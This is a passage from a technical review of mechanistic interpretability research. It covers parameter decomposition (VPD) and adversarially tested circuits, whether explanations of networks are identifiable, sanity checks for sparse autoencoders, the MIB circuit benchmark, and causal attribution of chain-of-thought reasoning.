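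The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For any given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output. This held for all three ways of counting parts. But the comparison favours VPD, because VPD is trained using the model's final output.

They therefore trained transcoders on the final output as well. These can receive either the intact model's activations or the outputs of earlier transcoders, including their errors. The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for. With 16 active features and intact inputs, they raised the loss by about 0.23, against 0.42 for VPD. When transcoders trained on intact inputs received the outputs of earlier transcoders instead, the loss rose by between 2.9 and 3.5. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42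 in every condition.

A substitute that computes what the original layer computes should not depend so heavily on errors from earlier layers. These transcoders had partly learned to correct for one another's errors, and a good score under one condition did not show this. VPD's stability is good evidence for it, although it had already been trained with many different partly disabled layers.

VPD also avoids feature splitting, at least in this model. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by the criterion they used in that test. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The masks discourage splitting for the same reason they rule out the lookup table.

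The researchers tested whether the subcomponents were interpretable by giving a language model several passages on which one subcomponent matters and one on which it doesn't, and having the model pick out the odd one. By this test, VPD's subcomponents were about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders, but only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

### Why the model predicts "her"

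After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents matter somewhere in this short prompt, but many affect other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for new importance values, minimizing the number of important subcomponents while ensuring that the model still predicted "her" at this position.

They first did this by ordinary ablation, switching the unimportant subcomponents down to their new importance values, with no random or adversarial masks. Six subcomponents were left, in two pathways:

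1. At "princess", two subcomponents in the first MLP layer pass information to a subcomponent of the last attention layer's value matrix. One in the output matrix then writes to the stream at "lost". This pathway carries the information that the person is female.
2. At "lost", two subcomponents in the third MLP layer respond to the verb and promote a pronoun.

Removing the last subcomponent of the first pathway changes the complete model's top prediction from "her" to "his", which is good evidence that the pathway matters in that model. The labels fit the subcomponents less neatly than the summary suggests. For example, one subcomponent at "princess" is active on female names and texts about women, but also in unrelated contexts, some of them apparently scientific.

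With only these six subcomponents, the probability of "her" rises from 0.586 to 0.895. The same six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". By the usual standards this is an excellent circuit, because it is small, makes sense to a reader, works on a new prompt and gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does.

The researchers then let an adversary vary the subcomponents that the search had marked as irrelevant, while the six important ones stayed fully on. After four steps of optimisation, the probability of "her" was below 0.0005. Tests with random masks had not revealed this weakness, and had raised the probability to 0.969. Using random masks during the search didn't help much either. The search then produced a set of 14 subcomponents, and the probability still fell below 0.0005 under attack.

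When they included the adversary in the search itself, 150 subcomponents survived. This larger graph gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is off and 0.443 under attack:

| What determines the prediction | Rest switched off | Rest set by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Complete model | 0.586 (nothing switched off) | |

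The larger graph is still incomplete, as the drop to 0.443 shows. It is also so complicated that the researchers could explain only its strongest pathways, which are nearly the same two as in the small graph.

A small circuit can pass one test and fail the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one subcomponent raises the logit of "his" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary search drops both. Removing only the second raises the logit of "his" by 5, and the model predicts "his" instead of "her". The intact model contains the first subcomponent, so its prediction of "her" depends on the second. A circuit without either looks cleaner because it contains no push toward "his" to cancel.

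This helps explain why small circuits so often outperform the models they come from. The six subcomponents show one way to produce "her", but they don't explain how the model arrives at 0.586 while its other parts promote other words. Drori's circuits for a nonsense task and Oskin's interchangeable sets of eight components also came from tests that switched off the rest of the model.

One objection is that the adversary creates mixtures of weights that the model never uses, so a failure under attack might reveal little about the intact model. A second example partly answers this. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and the adversarial search finds a graph of 158 subcomponents, some of which belong to the second attention layer's output matrix. Removing that subset from the complete model, with no adversary, lowers the probability to 0.015. In the ordinary test, where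 everything outside the graph is off, removing it leaves the probability at about 1.000, so that test would have dismissed parts that the intact model relies on. The adversarial test gave 0.021, close to the complete model's 0.015.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of the literature on finding circuits has this problem. They haven't repeated the published studies, so it is unknown how much each result would change. Wang and colleagues' completeness test partly addresses the problem, but it doesn't put back arbitrary parts of the rest of the model. When ordinary ablation finds a small circuit, it is safe to conclude that the circuit can produce the answer alone, but whether the remaining parts are irrelevant needs a separate test.

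The researchers ran the same analysis on "The prince lost", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The adversarial graph has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which appear at the same positions in the "princess" graph. The small graph again has six subcomponents, but those at "prince" are less specific to gender than those at "princess". When the researchers ran the "princess" prompt with the six subcomponents from the "prince" graph, the model predicted "his". This suggests that male pronouns are the default and that "princess" has to override that default.

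### Attention spread over several heads

Most circuit studies treat the attention head as the smallest unit of an attention layer. VPD has no such restriction, because the query matrix it decomposes covers all six heads. A subcomponent reads one direction of the stream but writes to the queries of every head at once. If $u_c^h$ is the part it writes to head $h$, the head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

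$$\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot z_i)\,\big(u_c^{h}\cdot R\,u_{c'}^{h}\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot z_j),$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents, $c'$ over key subcomponents, and $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. (The formula omits a constant scaling factor.) The middle factor consists only of weights. It therefore shows, before anyone runs a prompt, at which distances a pair of subcomponents will attract attention in each head.

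In the second attention layer, only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are in use. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent matter on nearly every token, and their interaction is strongest over short distances. Head 1 of this layer is a typical previous-token head, putting about 60% of its attention on the token just before, but the pair has a similar effect in several other heads. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. The behaviour therefore comes from a pair of subcomponents shared between heads, and "previous-token head" describes only the head where it is most obvious.

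The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this interaction matters on 16% of tokens. It draws attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head. Head 1 takes part in this too, so the relationship between heads and behaviours is many-to-many.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It strongly affects attention only if "it", "there" or a similar word came earlier, as in "there is". A verb late in a text can mistakenly attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This subcomponent is much more localised than the first, with most of its weight in two heads.

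These results show more about where the heads attend than about what information they carry. The heads involved in the previous-token behaviour each seem to read largely different information from the residual stream, perhaps because several heads can copy more together than a single head can. But the evidence for this is weak, and the researchers didn't trace how later layers use the information.

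### Rewriting one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent has a clear role, changing its write vector should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". A colon has many other uses, so always putting "o" after one would ruin ordinary text. They found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that are active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly anywhere else.

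They chose one and replaced its write vector with a multiple of the unembedding vector for "o":

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+(u_{\text{new}}-u_c)\,v_c^{\top}.$$

The edited subcomponent still reads the same direction, so it responds in the same places but now promotes "o". Its reading is negative on emoticons, so the new vector has to point away from "o" for their product to promote it. The edit worked and had limited effects on other text.

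The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA made the change with fewer side effects than the edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers also say they picked a task for which the model happened to have a few dedicated subcomponents. The experiment is evidence that the label was right, but it doesn't yet offer a better way to edit models.

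In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tried a harder edit on a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small. The model had learned to complete "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", the lines Python programmers conventionally write to abbreviate the names of two popular libraries. The researchers swapped the write vectors of subcomponents specific to each prompt and adjusted their lengths. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions on most other text hardly changed, and it still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts.

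The training doesn't reward subcomponents for working after such a swap, so this is stronger evidence than a successful ablation. The researchers tried the swap on only two pairs of subcomponents, which they had picked in advance. They also point out that short memorised phrases are relatively easy to edit, and that knowledge about the world will probably be harder.

### Decomposing only part of a model

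Vigouroux and Sharkey reduced the computation needed by decomposing only the mechanisms that the model uses on chosen texts. The rest of each matrix stays in one large remainder. The adversary can remove this remainder on the chosen texts, so the subcomponents must carry out the model's computation there without it. The remainder is always present on other texts.

Those other texts are essential. When the researchers decomposed the model using only the two Python prompts, the subcomponents reproduced the right completions, but removing those subcomponents damaged the model's predictions on unrelated text. With such a narrow set of inputs, a subcomponent can contain almost anything in the directions the inputs never use.

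They also returned to Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model and extracted the parts it uses to predict CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model containing only these subcomponents behaved roughly like the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but broke down on every other language tested. In English, it usually predicted "the". Some subcomponents were very specific, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

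This supports the general approach, but it isn't an independent replication because Sharkey also worked on VPD. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, who did not work on VPD, found in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) that VPD did badly on larger models. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models and used the odd-one-out test. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, VPD scored 0.20, the same as guessing, while their own method scored 0.62. VPD's subcomponents were also redundant. The sets of tokens on which two of them were active had an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for their own method.

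Cao and colleagues think VPD performs poorly because it learns mainly from the model's final output. In a deep model, that signal has to pass back through many layers to reach the matrix. Their method trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output and ties each piece to a feature of the activations. Adding the first change to VPD improved its results, which supports their explanation.

The failure suggests that VPD may not scale well, but the researchers were comparing it with their own method, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD usually needs several settings adjusted for each new model. The rival method also omits VPD's ablation losses, because they gave mixed or negative results. Its pieces may therefore have clearer labels without passing the test that revealed the six-part "princess" circuit.

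Cao and colleagues also applied their method to the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small. Without using the known circuit as a guide, the method found pieces of weight matrices that detect repeated names, carry out induction and make later heads attend less to the repeated name. This adds detail to Wang and colleagues' account of whole heads by identifying particular directions within them.

### How much robustness is enough?

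VPD's own decomposition passes the adversarial test only if the adversary doesn't try very hard. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the masked model's output diverged from the original as they gave the adversary more steps:

| Steps of adversarial optimisation | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that tokens drawn from the original model's distribution are typically about 2.3 times less probable under the masked model. At 40.2, the factor is more than $10^{17}$. Masking some combinations of subcomponents that VPD marks as irrelevant can therefore destroy the model's behaviour.

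However, perfect robustness would be the wrong target. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each change a logit by +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total effect is typically about 0.3, which rarely matters. But an adversary can shift the logit by about 5 by removing only the roughly 500 negative ones. To pass this test, a decomposition would have to include all 1,000 circuits as important, even though they normally have little effect on the model's output.

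When they evaluate a decomposition, the researchers reduce the problem by making the adversary use the same masks on every text in a batch. It can then exploit flaws that recur across texts but can't fit the noise in each one. The figures in the table already include this restriction, so the damage at 320 steps doesn't come only from noise on single prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is possible, but how much is enough remains an open question. This also leaves some doubt about the graph of 150 subcomponents, which might need more to withstand a stronger adversary and would have needed fewer against a weaker one.

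### Interactions and cost

A list of subcomponents doesn't explain how they combine. Between the two matrices of an MLP layer, each neuron applies its activation function to a sum of contributions from many subcomponents, so one subcomponent's effect can depend on the others. For example, if a neuron passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, a subcomponent that contributes +1 raises the output from 0 to 1 on its own, but has no effect when another contributes −1. VPD's graphs are attribution graphs, so they don't show how such contributions combine.

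These interactions may be manageable. Circuits for unrelated tasks would disrupt each other if they interacted strongly at the same neurons, so training should tend to separate them. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how often pairs of subcomponents make large contributions to the same neurons on the same tokens. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few that are active almost everywhere. They call the measure crude, and it doesn't show how much any interaction affects the output.

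VPD also assumes that a network is modular, using different mechanisms on different inputs. Subcomponents that matter on nearly every token are harder to interpret, because the texts on which they matter give little evidence of their role. Bushnaq and colleagues could interpret the previous-token pair from its weights, but they describe another such subcomponent, in the last attention layer, only as a kind of bias that helps set the typical size of activations.

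The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training that network alone took about twice as much computation as training the model. Targeted decomposition needs less computation, but the largest model on which Vigouroux and Sharkey tried it has 85 million weights outside its embeddings. Cao and colleagues used Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, but their comparison covered only one of its matrices.

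## Can different explanations fit the same network equally well?

Given the prompt "The princess lost", a set of 6 subcomponents and a set of 150 could each produce the prediction "her", but the larger set did better on a stricter test. Sometimes two explanations describe different computations and still pass every test available to researchers.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters uniquely. Suppose we know that $y=abx$ and observe that $y$ always equals $6x$. Then $a$ and $b$ could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, and further observations won't help. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They call two explanations incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour in the same way but describe different algorithms, or place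 the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could list every possible circuit instead of stopping at the first good one.

For each circuit, they removed the rest of the network and checked whether the answers were still right. They then tried to label every remaining neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right, with an average of about 536 valid sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

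A circuit can have so many labels because a gate has two possible outputs, while a neuron's activation can take many values, which can be divided into "on" and "off" in different ways. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2. The labels of later neurons have to be consistent with those of earlier ones, which rules out some combinations but leaves many.

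The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. One algorithm for XOR is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a". They scored each candidate mapping from steps to neurons by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. They tested only two of the 56 formulas that a network of this depth could compute, and found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each formula.

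As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models use the same weights for many tasks, which might reduce the number for them too. Size alone doesn't remove the problem, since the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

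The counts probably exaggerate the real disagreement. Two circuits in the list may differ only in a connection that has no effect. The search also tested each circuit with everything else removed, the kind of test that made the six-part "princess" circuit look complete. An adversarial test might rule out many of the 85 circuits. It would help less in choosing between labels, since all the labels for a given circuit describe the same neurons.

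### Why an unrestricted mapping can fit any algorithm

To explain a network with a proposed algorithm, researchers need a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task.

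A small example shows how. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first computes $D=a-b$ and then outputs $D+2b+c$. This is a strange way to add, but it always gives the right sum. On the input 1, 2, 3, $D$ is −1, and on 6, 5, 4 it is 1. If we set $D$ to 1 while the algorithm processes 1, 2, 3, it outputs 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. A mapping can make the network pass the corresponding test as follows:

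1. Every input produces a different pattern of activations, so the pattern identifies the input. The mapping rewrites the pattern for 1, 2, 3 as a pair consisting of $D=-1$ and a code for "1, 2, 3".
2. The experimenter replaces −1 with 1. No input produces the resulting pair, because $D$ is always −1 for 1, 2, 3.
3. The mapping has to turn this pair back into activations, and nothing restricts which ones. It can use a pattern that makes the later layers output 8.

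The network now passes, even if it never computed $a-b$. The mapping supplied the part of the algorithm that the network lacked.

The proof has five assumptions:

- One could list all the inputs, as is true of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
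- The network solves the task.

The second is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues argue that it usually holds in practice.

The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. The researchers therefore trained mappings on the Mary and John sentences, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The simplest mapping was linear, and the most flexible was an eight-layer neural network.

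With a flexible mapping, models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even with random, untrained weights. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the model can do the task, and these models can't. The most likely explanation is that the mapping learned the task from its million training examples and used the random layers above it only to produce the output. In the largest model, linear mappings came close to 100% only after full training, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

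Flexible mappings can also hide where a computation happens. In a small network that compares two pairs of vectors, linear mappings did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the relevant variables were no longer easy to manipulate there. Flexible mappings did not reveal this difference because they scored nearly 100% in all three layers.

Not every proposed algorithm fit the same network. One that copies the first vector and does all the comparing at the end scored about 50% with every kind of mapping. When trained on just 1,000 examples, the flexible mapping exceeded 99% on those examples, so it could memorise an alignment that it couldn't learn in general.

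### Interpretable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders, which don't require a proposed algorithm, can also produce convincing results on an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activate them. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random weights, but in the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher.

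A network with random weights still processes a given token fairly consistently, so a feature that fires only on "Tuesday" can get an accurate label. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the scores fell almost to chance. Features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features in the trained models became less specific to single tokens in later layers. The scores did not capture this difference. The labels for random networks can therefore be true, but they describe the text rather than anything the network learned.

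*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, this version scored close to ordinary autoencoders at producing interpretable features (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

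They conclude, correctly, that the usual scores can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. But training can still change a direction substantially while leaving it "close to random". A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random one can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction that training moves it toward, whereas two random directions in this model typically overlap by about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6, and the explained variance was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary autoencoder. Concept detection scores barely fell, perhaps because a few of the 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance.

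They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one found only 3. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is usual in real models, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance in that test, so this measure didn't distinguish them.

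*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a later study of how much data autoencoders need, also concludes that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The simplest remedy is to restrict the mapping, usually to linear functions. In the Pythia experiments, this restriction stopped the untrained models from passing. But a network may store a variable in a form that no linear mapping can read. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that do this, but reports no known case of such a causal variable in a pretrained language model. Linearity is therefore a reasonable default, although it doesn't make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues used simple mappings between gates and groups of neurons and still found 159 that fit perfectly.

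Another remedy is to test the mapping on new inputs, but new sentences may not be enough if they reuse names from the mapping's training data. Sutter and colleagues scored the Pythia mappings on sentences they had not used for training, and the untrained models still passed. When the test sentences also contained names the mapping had not been trained on, the flexible mapping failed on the untrained model but remained perfect on the trained one. This result is the best evidence in these studies that a test can distinguish a mechanism in the network from one supplied by the mapping.

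Testing two explanations on new inputs can't distinguish them if both are right on every input. Apart from small amounts of noise, XOR has only four inputs, and every explanation that Méloux and colleagues list is right on all four.

Researchers could also prefer the shortest description, provided they include the mapping in its length. This counts against the explanation of the untrained Pythia model, which needed a more complex mapping than the trained one for a perfect score. But no principle determines how much an extra layer in the mapping must improve accuracy to be justified. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about complex probes and never settled it.

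Brevity helps even less when the candidate explanations are about equally short. "A or b, but not both" requires one negation and "a without b, or b without a" requires two, but that difference is hardly evidence about which one a particular network uses. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

One proposal is that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and give a causal justification for leaving out any component. The adversarial ablations used in parameter decomposition are one way to check such omissions. This proposal seems more promising than counting parts because it requires more evidence about the network instead of relying on a preference for simple explanations.

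### When several explanations can be right

Some of these explanations may be compatible. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Two explanations of a neural network can also both be correct at different levels of abstraction, as when the Clock and Pizza algorithms both implement the same, more abstract algorithm for modular addition.

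This doesn't resolve the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at a single level. Those explanations can still all be partly right. If two algorithms both have perfect interchange scores, each correctly predicts the effects of the swaps it describes. A network may also contain two complete circuits for the same answer. The explanations conflict only when someone claims that one of them is the whole mechanism.

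The purpose of an explanation can determine whether it matters that others fit equally well. Finding one of two sufficient circuits may be enough to change one answer, but not to remove a behaviour, because the other circuit will still produce it. An explanation that works only for names in the training data is of little use for either purpose. For some purposes, researchers may not have to choose an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm for estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either.

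It is sensible to judge explanations by their use, but what a successful test shows then depends on that use. A mapping that lets researchers control a model's output is useful even if the model never normally computes the variable. To explain why the model made a particular prediction, researchers have to show that the model normally computes that variable.

### A benchmark with a planted circuit

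If researchers build the mechanism themselves, they can check whether a method finds it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included such a test in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They trained a model to complete the Mary and John sentences using a circuit they had specified, then used each method to rank the model's connections by importance. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5.

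Ordinary language models have no answer key, so the benchmark measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Let $m$ be the lead of the right answer over the answer to a contrasting prompt. For a circuit $C_k$ that contains a share $k$ of the connections in the network $N$,

$$f(C_k)=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{distance}=\int_0^1|1-f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

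where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A distance of 0 means that circuits of all sizes match the model. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain 10% of the connections and match perfectly from then on, the distance is 0.1.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported scores for eight new methods from three teams. The table compares two of them with some of the original methods. A dash means there is no reported score.

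| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Mary and John, GPT-2 small (distance) | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B (distance) | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over several inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
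| Attribution patching, averaged over several activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| New: combination of four methods | – | 0.03 | 0.04 | – |
| New: keep only connections with consistent effects | – | 0.02 | 0.08 | – |

A method's success on one test is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. Exact patching has one of the two best scores in the table on GPT-2 small, but it did worse than a random ranking on the planted circuit. This may be partly because it is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also tests one connection at a time, so it can miss interactions between connections. The method that did best on the planted circuit did worst of the three attribution methods on science questions.

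A method that scores well on the planted circuit can recover the intended mechanism in one model trained to contain it. The method might still fail on mechanisms that arise from ordinary training, because those could involve many more components.

### What a small distance leaves open

A small distance shows that the connections a method ranks highest reproduce the model's lead under one kind of ablation. It doesn't show what those connections do or whether another set would work as well. Six methods in the table score within 0.01 of one another on GPT-2 small, and they could have done so with different circuits.

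The measure also gives little weight to the smallest circuits, which are the easiest to understand. A method could score 0.01 even if its circuits recovered nothing until they included 1% of all connections. In a large model, 1% can be far more connections than a person could follow.

The benchmark's other circuit measure averages $f$ itself, and higher is better. On the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, the combination of four methods scored 2.43, meaning that its circuits, averaged over all sizes, had well over twice the intact model's effect. This measure is useful for finding components that support an answer. But a circuit can score highly by omitting the components that oppose the answer, which makes it a wrong explanation of the lead the model actually has.

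A separate track tests methods for finding where a model stores a proposed variable. Distributed alignment search, which learns linear directions, did best among the original methods, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary entries of the activation vector. Distributed alignment search reached 99% in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B when the variable was the correct answer to an easy science question, but only 65% when it was the carried 1 in a two-digit sum. The search may have missed the variable, or Llama may not add by carrying, in which case a low score is correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't seem to add by carrying.

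Arad and colleagues report that one team improved on these results, partly by using non-linear mappings. The experiments on untrained models make such gains hard to interpret, since a more flexible mapping can raise the score without revealing anything about the model. As a safeguard, the benchmark's private test for the Mary and John sentences uses names absent from the training data. Running the same mapping on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the score comes from the mapping alone.

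## Can such accounts be given for the largest models, and are complete ones needed?

The networks that researchers have explained in most detail are tiny by current standards. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters, while the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, have trillions. Large models are also harder to explain because they process much longer texts and often reach a decision over thousands of tokens.

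### What grows with scale

A larger model uses more components for each token, though a smaller share of its total, as inneratom-ai found for neurons in dense models. Longer texts add still more to explain. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters solve hard maths problems, and its responses averaged 4,208 tokens. The model has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each, and every head can attend to every earlier position, so a response of average length involves about 17 billion attention shares. An experienced person usually needs one to two hours to understand the attribution graph for a single token. At that rate, understanding the graphs for every token in such a response would take two to four years of full-time work.

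In a mixture-of-experts model, an explanation also has to cover the router. If a neuron in one expert promotes "Rome", part of the reason for the prediction is that the router sent the token to that expert. Suppose two experts score 2.01 and 2.00 for the last available slot. An ablation elsewhere that lowers the first score by 0.02 swaps one small MLP for another, so a tiny change can have a large effect. Attribution patching can miss this because it estimates effects from the slope at the original activations. Cammarata reports that neurons are about as easy to interpret in mixture-of-experts models as in dense ones, even with trillions of parameters, but a neuron's label doesn't explain why the router sent the token to that neuron's expert.

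Models also increasingly work as agents that call tools and read the results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach to Google DeepMind's interpretability team. A search result that isn't in the weights can determine what a model does next.

### From one token to a chain of reasoning

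Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that their model solves on 25% to 75% of attempts. The weights and the prompt are the same each time, so success depends on which tokens the program draws at random. Explaining one forward pass doesn't show which of those draws mattered. The researchers therefore analysed whole sentences, using one correct and one incorrect response to each problem.

One way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model before and after it, making the model answer immediately each time. By this measure, sentences that carry out calculations matter most, but an earlier sentence may have made the calculation inevitable. For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model begins by multiplying five digits by four bits to get 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't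 count. A sentence that proposed checking the result another way could change the final answer without containing any arithmetic.

The researchers' main method lets the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence $S$ and 100 times from just after it. It then compares the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer in runs that keep $S$, and $A'$ is the final answer in runs where the model wrote a sentence $T$ with a different meaning instead. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of the runs that keep $S$ but in only 40% of the runs that replace it, and answers 20 in all the others. The importance of $S$ is then $0.4\ln(0.4/0.8)+0.6\ln(0.6/0.2)\approx 0.38$. By this measure, sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step matter more than those that recall facts or calculate.

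The method takes a lot of computation, since testing every sentence in an average response requires about 14,000 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues also tried blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how the predictions of later tokens changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of 20 responses, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this correlation substantial because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects. Still, with correlations this low, the two methods will often disagree about which sentences influenced which.

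Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a cheaper method called AttriCoT. It removes one sentence at a time, keeps the rest of the text as written, and runs the model once on the result. That single run gives a new probability for every later sentence. The method then fits a linear formula for each sentence $t$:

$$\frac{1}{n_t}\log P(\text{sentence } t)\approx \gamma_t+\sum_{s<t}\beta_{s,t}\,I_s,$$

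where $n_t$ is the sentence's length in tokens, $I_s$ is 1 if the earlier sentence $s$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\beta_{s,t}$ is the influence of $s$ on $t$. A response with 144 sentences needs roughly 150 runs, including those for the question.

Wei and colleagues tested the scores on four reasoning models and five datasets by removing parts of the text and measuring the effect on the model's output. On school maths problems, AttriCoT's largest gains over a sentence-blocking method from *Thought Anchors* were 15% to 30%, depending on the model, and its largest gains over asking a language model which steps mattered were 70% to 165%.

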